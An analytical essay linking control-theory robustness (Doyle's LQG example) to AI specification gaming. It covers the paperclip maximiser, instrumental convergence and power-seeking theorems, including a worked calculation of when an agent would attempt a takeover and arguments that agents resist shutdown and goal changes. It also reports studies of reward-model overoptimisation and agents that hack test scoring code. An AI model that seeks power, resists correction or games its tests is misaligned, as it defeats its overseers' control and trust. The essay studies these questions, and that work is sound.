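| Fictitious disturbance on $x_2$ | Range of stable gains | Cost relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| none (Doyle's LQG) | 0.92 to 1.06 | 1 |
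| 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 to 2.46 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.52 to 6.05 | about 600 |

Nearly all the extra cost comes from measurement noise, because an estimator that reacts strongly to the measurement passes that noise on to the actuator. Whether the extra cost is acceptable depends on how accurately the engineer knows the actuator's strength. If the assumed strength may be wrong by 20%, the controller in the third row is much better, because the optimal controller's cost becomes infinite once the loop is unstable.

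The fictitious disturbance no longer describes anything in the plant, so the lecture slides *LQG/Loop Transfer Recovery (LTR)* call the method "not a conventional optimal control problem". The designer uses optimal control methods to produce a loop with good margins, much as engineers adjust quadratic weights until they like the response. Ursu and Toader (2026) regard this flexibility as a strength of LQG and argue that the lack of guaranteed margins does not discredit the whole theory.

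Noll objects in *A generalization of the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Loop Transfer Recovery procedure (LQG/LTR)* that LTR severely degrades the original performance and does not work for non-minimum-phase plants, which include those that first respond in the wrong direction. Noll's alternative is to keep the original cost and add robustness as a constraint. The designer first uses LTR to find an adequate level of robustness, then searches for the controller with the lowest LQG cost among those at least that robust. This gives better performance for the same robustness but is harder to compute.

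Such constraints come from robust control, the branch of control theory that designs controllers for a range of possible plants. Its best-known measure, the $H_\infty$ norm, is the largest factor by which a system amplifies a signal at any frequency. A tall peak in amplification means that the loop is close to instability, but if the peak is narrow, it may contribute little to an LQG cost, which adds up the effects of noise over all frequencies. In MacMillan and McCuller's LQG designs, the peak reached about 70 times the amplification at zero frequency. They added a limit on the peak and obtained controllers with acceptable, adjustable margins.

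Controllers that learn from trials need the same kind of correction. Venkataraman and Seiler point out that training with a larger disturbance $w$ makes the margins on Doyle's example smaller. Varying the actuator's strength at random during training did help, because fragile controllers then scored badly.

None of these methods removes the need for a reasonably accurate model. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues note in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) that some plants lack robustness under any controller. They also studied how much data an engineer needs to learn a good controller for a plant modelled on Doyle's. As the action penalty and the measurement noise shrink together by a factor of 100, the performance lost to a given small error in the model grows about 1,000-fold. For a fixed way of collecting data, the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to that loss,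 whichever learning algorithm the engineer uses.

### Is this perverse instantiation?

Doyle's controller minimises its written cost, which has no term for tolerance of error. On his plant, tolerance competes with performance, as the table of costs shows, so the optimal controller has almost no tolerance. The same thing happened to the third good when the proxy counted only the first two. Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, describes the result of literally minimising cost as "cheap, fragile garbage". He argues that designers have to write everything they might care about into the cost, the constraints or the method of solution.

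The LQR's cost contains no term for tolerance either, yet the LQR keeps at least a 60° phase margin and tolerates the loss of half its gain. Leaving tolerance out of the cost therefore does not always sacrifice it. If every state is measured, a designer can demand smaller deviations without losing these margins. In Skogestad's LQR examples, however, tolerance of delay shrinks towards zero as $q$ rises and control tightens.

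Doyle's example differs from the bottle factory and the whales because the controller fails even by the designer's own formula. An owner who sells every whale gets the highest possible score in reality as well as on paper. But if the actuator on Doyle's plant is 10% too strong, the deviation grows without limit, and so does the written cost. This harm requires both an omission from the cost and an error in the model, so correcting either one would prevent it.

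Doyle's controller, like the heater with the window left ajar, counts as perverse instantiation if the specification includes the model. Otherwise, the failure is a modelling error that the choice of cost function made far more dangerous.

The controller with the maximised upper gain margin fits Bostrom's definition more closely. It achieves its stated goal on the modelled plant, where the loop tolerates a 3.5-fold rise in gain. But anyone who asks for a large upper gain margin presumably wants a loop that stays stable despite errors in gain, and this one becomes unstable if the gain falls by 0.35%.

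## What does the paperclip maximiser argue, and does the argument go through?

The controllers in the engineering cases act through a heater, a fishing fleet or an actuator, which limits the harm they can do. The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an agent without such limits. Its objective, like that of Wiener's bottle factory, counts only output, but bankruptcy never stops its production.

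### Two readings

According to Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, first mentioned the idea on the mailing list of the extropians, a group of technological optimists. An older version of the entry, *paperclip maximizer*, traced the idea to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003.

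Bostrom used paperclips twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper about machines that vastly outperform the best human brains in practically every field. He first gave making paperclips as an example of a "completely arbitrary" goal that such a superintelligence might have and would resist any attempt to alter. Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers make an unspecified "big mistake" in designing the goal system, and the machine turns the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

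Yudkowsky later said he meant that the designers gave the machine some other goal, but its internal processes settled on one that looks completely arbitrary to people. The Alignment Forum entry now uses the term "molecular squiggles", which nobody would ask for. On the common reading, somebody told the machine to make paperclips and chose the goal badly.

Only the common reading describes perverse instantiation. Yudkowsky's version is an inner failure, which a better objective may not prevent. Once the machine has the goal, though, the rest of the argument is the same on both readings. It has four premises:

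- Intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a very capable agent may pursue something that people find worthless.
- Most final goals give an agent reason to acquire resources and to resist shutdown or changes to its goal.
- The goal has no upper limit, so more resources always help.
- The agent is powerful enough to overcome human opposition.

### Is intelligence compatible with any goal?

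Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this premise the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. This preference may be irrational, but it need not make him worse at planning.

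Optimal control modestly supports the thesis. The same mathematics that gives a stabilising gain for one cost function also gives a gain that pushes the plant away from its target, if doing so lowers the cost.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not imply that every combination is easy to build. Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that a system trained for a task may be more likely to acquire a desire to do that task than any other particular desire. This objection hardly affects the common reading, in which the designers chose the goal themselves. But Yudkowsky's reading needs a further claim about how training goes wrong, which does not follow from the orthogonality thesis.

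### Do most goals favour acquiring resources?

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar means, including survival, unchanged goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi can use extra matter to build computers, and one that wants paperclips can turn it into paperclips.

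Gallow distinguishes the claim that resources would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue them. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes time and usually fails. Whether an agent will pursue resources depends on how useful they would be, but also on what the agent would have to give up, the risks and its other options.

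To find out what follows from intelligence alone, Gallow treats the agent's desires as unknown and draws them at random. Each possible outcome gets an independent value, and no outcome is worth more than another on average. In a single decision with no later choices, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either of two options, so random desires alone do not favour seizing resources over, for example, dancing.

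Gallow did find that the agent is biased towards acts with more certain results and towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it will later choose between A and B, and a change of desires would make it choose A. If it now prefers A, the change makes no difference to what it gets, and if it now prefers B, the change would lose it the option it prefers. An agent like this may well resist people who want to shut it down and alter its goals.

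The agent also favours acts that can lead to more choices. If it can take one of ten prizes offered on successive days, and their values all come from the same distribution, the first is its favourite only one time in ten, so it usually waits. But this is not a bias towards survival. It favours a round of Russian roulette over a safe option if the safe option ends the game and surviving the round leads to the same choice again. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but gives at best weak support to the view that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default.

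Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also argues that even agents that pursue power need not pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He has many uses for money, for example, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that the usual scenarios assume a single overriding goal, whereas intelligence needs several values to stay adaptive in an unpredictable world.

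Giving an agent several goals helps only if at least one of them counts against taking over. An agent that values paperclips, staples and drawing pins still has no reason to leave people any metal.

### The power-seeking theorems

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known attempt to prove a form of instrumental convergence. In their model, as Thorstad presents it, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards discounted. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

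A simplified case shows how the proof works. Suppose a very patient agent can either shut down or enter a room with two states, and can stay in either state for good. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two room states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them and a room state gets it in the other four, so most assignments favour the room. If the room had 99 states, shutdown would be best in only one case in 100.

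The theorem generalises this. Suppose two acts lead to separate parts of the model, and one part contains a relabelled copy of everything available in the other. Then, whatever the rewards, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the act that leads to more options as favour the other. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

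Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. An agent could keep its options open in order to save whales. An argument from the theorem to catastrophe also requires premises about the agent's goals and how much power it would need to achieve them.

Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how the model describes shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and the room has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 98% of cases, so the same reasoning predicts that most agents will go there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. Thorstad answers that, if so, the number of states was never a good guide to what agents do.

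Thorstad's last objection is the most damaging. The theorem counts rearrangements of an agent's values, but training does not assign values at random. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to being one.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers a reply that does not rely on random goals. It argues that training itself may encourage power-seeking, because gaining power often produces results that earn reward. Penalising the power-seeking that people notice could then teach a system to seek power discreetly or where nobody is monitoring.

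In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney replied to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. On his simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, and others besides. An agent with randomly chosen goals is then more likely to take the more powerful position. If the larger set of distributions extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or computing power might make it do, the agent is almost certain to take that position. Survival usually counts as more power, because a surviving agent can choose to do nothing, which has much the same result as being destroyed. These comparisons don't relabel any states, so Dreamland does not affect them.

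Real options rarely include one another in this way. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank all options and predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leaves the other nine at 1/12 each.

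| Agent's goals | Expected score, ruling one out | Expected score, raising one |
|---|---|---|
| nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Neither position is more powerful for both agents, because the one that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome and the one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome.

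Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, so Thorstad's point about training still stands. Together these papers support a limited form of convergence. If an option adds to an agent's abilities and requires little sacrifice, taking it is the better choice under most goals. How far the agent would go depends on how many resources it could use for its goal and on its chance of winning.

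### Patching the goal

Choosing a kinder goal than paperclips may not avoid the problem. Bostrom considered several in his 2014 book, and John Danaher discusses them in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. If the goal is to make people smile, the programmers may have jokes in mind, but the system can achieve it more efficiently by paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. If they forbid direct interference with those muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is to make people happy, it can implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

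Each amendment forbids one method and leaves the objective unchanged. Suppose an hour of smiling takes 1 unit of resources to produce by paralysis, 2 by brain stimulation and 50 by jokes. Banning paralysis moves the optimum to brain stimulation. The system starts telling jokes only when the programmers have banned every method that uses fewer resources, including those that only the system has found. A more capable search makes this harder because it finds more such methods.

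Bostrom's sequence shows that ruling out the failures people have imagined is weak evidence that none remain. It does not prove that every patch fails, because a good enough constraint can make a poor objective harmless, as the contract that guaranteed 4 units of the omitted good did. Danaher considers the objection that a clever system would know what its programmers meant, and quotes Bostrom's answer that the system might know this without having it as its goal.

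### Infrastructure profusion

Bostrom treats perverse instantiation as one kind of "malignant" failure. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his book, defines malignant failure as failure that involves human extinction. Another kind is infrastructure profusion, in which an agent turns more and more resources into means of achieving a goal that looks modest. Danaher regards this as a special case of perverse instantiation. Bostrom also discusses "mind crime", the mistreatment of conscious beings that an AI simulates.

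One of Bostrom's examples looks much like an optimal control problem. The agent maximises the time-discounted integral of its future reward signal. It could take over its own reward circuit and hold the signal at its maximum. Even then, it would still have a use for resources, because they could help it keep the signal there.

Bostrom also imagined an AI with the goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The AI turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician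 just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Settling the hypothesis did not require a solar system, and an AI was able to help without seizing anything. But Bostrom's example concerns an agent that cares only about having the right answer, however hard the problem is, whereas Claude was assisting in a search that a person directed. Even after checking a proof, Bostrom's agent would face some tiny probability that it had misremembered the result of the check, and it could reduce that probability with more computers. The mathematicians stopped after a few checkers because they had other uses for their time.

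### Make exactly one million

Bostrom argued that even an agent with a fixed target might never stop using resources. His examples were an agent with a goal of only 32 paperclips (2012) and one with a goal of a million (2014). A sensible agent never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded, because its senses or memory may be wrong. If the goal is at least a million, it can make spares. If the goal is exactly a million, spares would spoil the result, so it counts and inspects the paperclips repeatedly, and builds better instruments and computers to do so.

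In the 2012 paper, the agent would continue "if there were no relevant cost" to it, a condition that is easy to overlook. A small calculation shows how much the argument depends on this condition.

Let success be worth 1, and suppose that the agent has made its paperclips and puts the chance of a mistake at 1%. Each check finds and corrects half of the remaining mistakes, so it halves the doubt. (Correction matters, because information that could never change a decision has no value to the agent.) Check number $n$ then raises the probability of success by $0.01/2^n$. If a check costs a millionth of the value of success, it is worth making only while

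$$\frac{0.01}{2^n} > 0.000001, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad 2^n < 10{,}000$$

The agent stops after 13 rounds, since $2^{13}$ is 8,192 and $2^{14}$ is 16,384. The 13th check gains 1.22 millionths and loses one millionth, while a 14th would gain only 0.61 millionths for the same loss.

| Cost of one check, as a share of the value of success | Rounds of checking | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| one thousandth | 3 | 0.125% |
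| one millionth | 13 | 1.2 in a million |
| one billionth | 23 | 1.2 in a billion |
| one trillionth | 33 | 1.2 in a trillion |
| nothing | never stops | approaches zero |

Because checks use resources, the total amount of checking worth doing is also limited. Perfect certainty would raise the agent's probability of success by only one percentage point, so no programme of checks is worthwhile if it uses resources worth more than 1% of the value of success.

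The LQR also needs a penalty on action, because without one it has no optimal gain. In the one-state plant with $a = 1$ and a weight of 24 on deviation, dividing the penalty on action by a million raises the optimal gain from 6 to about 4,900. The number of checks grows much more slowly, rising by only 20 rounds when the penalty on each check is divided by a million.

But such a penalty must be specified well. Suppose the designer penalises the agent for using electricity from the grid. Checks that run on the agent's own solar panels then incur no penalty, and because land is a variable the objective omits, the agent has reason to cover the countryside with panels.

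Later checks may also use up less. If the first check uses up a millionth and each later one half as much as the last, every check gains 5,000 times what it uses up, and the agent never stops. Bostrom expects something like this in space, where self-copying probes would make each additional resource easier to collect. He argues that expansion might therefore continue indefinitely despite steeply declining returns.

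Designers could instead ask for at least a 95% probability of success. The agent in the example starts at 99%, so it would have no reason to check. Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees the agent would reach 95% by a method people find sensible. A threshold gives the same score to every plan that meets it, including one that dismantles the Earth. A small penalty for using resources would favour a more modest plan, provided that the penalty covers whatever the destructive plan would destroy.

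### Broad and narrow goals

A goal's scope is how much of the world it concerns and for how long. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is as broad as a goal can be. A target of one million paperclips limits the quantity, but Bostrom's re-checking argument shows that this may not be enough. Limiting the area may not be enough either. He points out that an agent that cares only about its home planet could still use resources from elsewhere to defend it and to compute better ways of running it.

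Limits on time do more. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would only delay the milk. After the delivery, though, the agent might still find it worthwhile to check that it had delivered milk and to correct any mistake. The goal "Deliver a quart of milk within ten minutes" removes the reason to keep checking, because after ten minutes nothing can change whether the agent succeeded.

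A deadline limits how long an agent acts but not how drastically, so the agent might still drive through a crowd to arrive in nine minutes. The objective also gives no value to anything that happens after the deadline, as in the 30-year whaling plan. Many goals people have for capable agents, such as running a company, have no end date. A yearly quota of a million paperclips gives the agent a reason to survive into next year, but also a reason to avoid conflicts that might stop production.

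*Superintelligence 12* suggests short time horizons, goals that take few resources to fulfil and aversion to risk as ways to make long-term investment less attractive. Discounting has a limited effect because only the delay between launch and return matters. Bostrom notes that an agent considering a probe launch 100 million years from now would discount the resources spent on the launch almost as heavily as the resources the probe would bring. At 5% a year, resources that arrive 100 years after launch must be worth about 150 times those spent, whenever the launch takes place. That would rule out only slow expansion.

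### Is the agent powerful enough to win?

Bostrom predicts unlimited expansion only for a "singleton", a superintelligence with no significant rivals. Expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that can't easily gather and use resources, or that compete with others of similar power. The Alignment Forum entry adds that, even without a sudden jump in intelligence, a system of roughly human ability might take control in a highly automated society through some trick in a narrow field.

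Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so that power would serve nearly every goal, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. It then matters much less that smaller amounts of power are hard to rank. But Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what an AI will do in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

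How much power the agent needs before a takeover attempt is worthwhile depends on its goal. Suppose a factory agent can count on making a trillion paperclips if it cooperates with people. A successful takeover would let it turn the whole mass of the Earth into about $6 \times 10^{27}$ one-gram paperclips, and a failed one would leave it with none. If the agent values every paperclip equally, it should attempt the takeover when its chance of success is better than about one in six quadrillion.

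If an agent's goal is to have exactly one million paperclips and it is already 99% sure that it has them, taking over the world to count them again can raise its probability of success by at most one percentage point. If the attempt carries even a 2% risk that people destroy the paperclips, it makes success less likely. The prospect of human resistance can therefore deter the agent from checking this way even if the designer specified no penalty for checking, but only while the agent has a real chance of losing.

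The argument therefore holds for an agent that maximises something without limit, gives no weight to anything else and has almost any chance of taking over. An agent with a bounded goal has much less reason to attempt a takeover, but may still have some if it risks nothing by trying. How likely people are to build either kind of agent is a separate question. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about". Thorstad replies to arguments of this kind that such a strong claim needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that the theorems do not provide one. Gallow thinks the question requires empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to desire, if they have desires at all.

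## What do trained controllers and AI agents do with faulty objectives?

Researchers have given faulty objectives to many systems weaker than the paperclip maximiser, which nobody can run as an experiment. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) lists around 60 cases in which a system satisfied its objective as written without producing the intended result. Many of the best-known cases come from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

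In the computer game Coast Runners, designers wanted a boat to finish a race quickly. To make learning easier, they added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly, because this earned more reward than finishing the race. A robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The reward didn't specify where the red block should end up, so the arm flipped it upside down.

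A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead exploited a bug in the simulator's physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues still count this as specification gaming because they treat the training environment as part of the specification.

A list of failures cannot show how often they happen. But Krakovna and colleagues made a testable prediction that a small fault in the objective could matter more as learning algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one misses.

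### Controllers with slightly wrong rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this prediction on control problems. They trained neural networks in four simulators, using nine faulty rewards, and scored the results on the reward the designer was assumed to want. To vary capability, they changed the networks' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator.

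| Simulator | Fault in the reward | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | acceleration penalised too little | no | no |
| Traffic | lane changes penalised too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed replaces journey time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | health cost weighted too low | no | no |
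| Epidemic | political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Blood glucose | medical risk replaces cost of treatment | yes | no |
| Riverraid (a video game) | smooth movement weighted too low | no | no |
| Riverraid | penalty for shooting added | no | no |

In the clearest case, a neural network controlled some of the cars where a slip road joined a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed, which seemed equivalent. Small networks learned to merge their cars, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never let them join.

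Stopping one car can raise the average speed of the whole group. Suppose nine cars are on a 3 km stretch of motorway and a tenth wants to join. If it merges, everyone drives at 25 metres per second and takes 120 seconds. If it stops, the other nine drive at 30 metres per second and take 100 seconds. The average speed of all ten cars rises from 25 to 27 metres per second, even though one is standing still. The average journey time, however, gets worse if the tenth car takes more than 300 seconds, and it grows without limit if that car never moves.

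In the epidemic simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the controller decides each day whether to tighten, relax or keep the restrictions. The faulty reward counted public health and the economy but left out politics. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also penalised restrictions imposed when few people were visibly ill, which the public might resent.

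The glucose controller chose an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Its reward was a medical measure of the risk of dangerous blood sugar levels, while the true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so avoiding one visit saved as much as about 4,200 units cost. At those prices, the larger networks' treatment cost more.

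All five drops in true reward came from faulty objectives, but they are not equally convincing as examples of harm. Many patients and doctors would prefer the larger glucose controller, and many public health officials the larger epidemic controller, so Pan and colleagues' verdict on these two depends on whose intent the true reward represents. The traffic result is more convincing because hardly anyone wants a car to wait on a slip road forever.

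In one of the four harmless cases, Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew more skilfully and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the true score. Some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it, but this had little to do with the penalty on shooting.

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell suddenly at some network size. The three-goods example had no sudden fall, because its optimiser moved labour away from the omitted good in small steps. On the slip road, merging smoothly and stopping are distinct behaviours, so results from a series of small networks are a poor guide to what a larger one will do.

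Pan and colleagues also varied capability without changing the size of the network. When the traffic controller could choose its acceleration more precisely, its score on the faulty reward hardly changed, but its true reward fell. In the epidemic simulator, more disease testing gave the controller better information and had a similar but slight effect. In Riverraid, underweighting smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose at first and then fell. A finding that a faulty reward is harmless may therefore hold only for the kind of capability that the experimenters varied.

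Most of these faulty rewards were strongly related to the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 runs of each controller they checked, and it was positive for every fault except the use of average speed in place of journey time.

### Optimising a learned reward

The rewards in those simulators were formulas. Developers of language models often use a reward model instead, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model optimises such a proxy harder.

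Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the language model's answers with the gold model.

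They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. For both methods, Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the optimised system gives each answer with the same probability as the original and grows as the two differ more. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward followed

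$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy model and the amount of data. Gao and colleagues set the original model's average gold reward to zero and used the standard deviation as the unit for measuring changes.

For best-of-$n$ sampling the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the formula can be tabulated. The values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ are illustrative.

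| Answers sampled | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, which here corresponds to about 1,400 answers, and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance (about 2.7 times). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small $d$, because its slope is infinite at zero.

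Normally distributed random noise in the proxy does not explain the downturn. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer whose proxy score is 4 above average then has an expected true reward 2 above average. Half the apparent gain is noise, but the expected true reward still rises with the proxy score. Since the measured gold reward eventually fell, either the errors did not fit these assumptions or the proxy was systematically wrong about the answers it scored highest.

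Gao and colleagues found larger gains and less damage with larger proxy models and with more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. The researchers expected a language model with 6 billion parameters to exploit the proxy much faster than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger language model gained less from optimisation, mainly because it started from better answers.

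*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in direct alignment methods, even though these adjust a language model from preference data without training a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described the results for these methods, with the language model GPT-4 judging which answers were better. The exact shape of the curves is less certain, because a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

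Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the gain can grow with the amount of preference data. Their argument treats each possible answer as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ such draws is typically no more than about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. A limit $K$ on the KL divergence restricts the gain in a similar way. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, the two limits together give

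$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2M)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, three proxy models and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires quadrupling the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing $K$ only in proportion to the logarithm of $M$, because optimising further risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

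These experiments used artificial judges, but learned rewards have gone wrong in commercial models too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case, disclosed by OpenAI in April 2026, in which one of the company's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train newer models. Several models ended up fixated on creatures, which was embarrassing but harmless.

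### Language models as regulators

Language models can also fail at a control task even when the objective isn't faulty. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) had two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, manage simple quantities for 100 steps, with ten runs of each task. At every step, the model received the current state, its scores and the full history, and output one or two numbers.

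Both models rarely failed to hold a single quantity near its target. The quantity drifted at random, and the model could add to it or wait. Each unit added earned one point, but once the quantity was more than 10 units off target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of deviation.

With two independent quantities, both models sometimes began well and then drove one quantity far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini started adding 15, 20, 25 and then 30 units to a quantity that was already more than 300 above its target of 100. At step 99 it added 325 units, leaving the quantity 10,984 above target. That action earned 325 points but brought a penalty of about 110,000.

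In another task, the models had 10 units per step to divide between two totals. The reward was logarithmic, as in the three-goods example, with a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put all 10 into the same total. The totals finished at 1,076 and 154. Ignoring the penalty, this earned about 254 points, whereas equal totals would have earned about 337.

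Pihlakas and Kuriakose also included a harvesting problem, in which the stock could not exceed 20 units and regrew fast enough for the model to take 5 units at every step indefinitely. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed regrowth. In one of GPT-4o mini's runs, the model cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units while the stock stayed at its maximum. Unlike the whale owner, it took too little, and it left about 40% of the sustainable catch unharvested.

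Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that the runaway totals are not true specification gaming, although they look like the work of a maximiser. The scores rewarded the intended behaviour, so a model that exploited them perfectly would have kept everything in balance, and the models did not exploit a bug. The cause may be goal misgeneralisation, if training had left the models with a habit of pushing numbers upwards. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also raise the possibility that the models copied the pattern of their own recent actions and continued it regardless of the consequences. Explicitly telling the models to balance the two totals improved the results but did not eliminate the failures.

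Both models were small and date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current models. But the experiment shows that a system can imitate a paperclip maximiser for a while without having an objective that rewards doing so.

### Agents that cheat on tests

Recent studies mostly concern agents that write code or use computers. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, described agents from several developers that sought impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them and showed awareness that users did not want this behaviour. Instructing agents to behave as intended did not always work. In one set of results listed by MIRI, agents cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt told them to use only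 methods that the task's designer probably intended.

The usual labels are hard to apply here. The agent exploits a bug, or at least a weakness, in the test's scoring program, but the test score is not the reward that trained the agent. If training rewarded passing tests by any means, the objective was faulty and the agent is still doing what it learned. If training rewarded only honest solutions, the cheating comes from a misgeneralised goal. Outside testers can rarely tell which happened, because they don't see the training.

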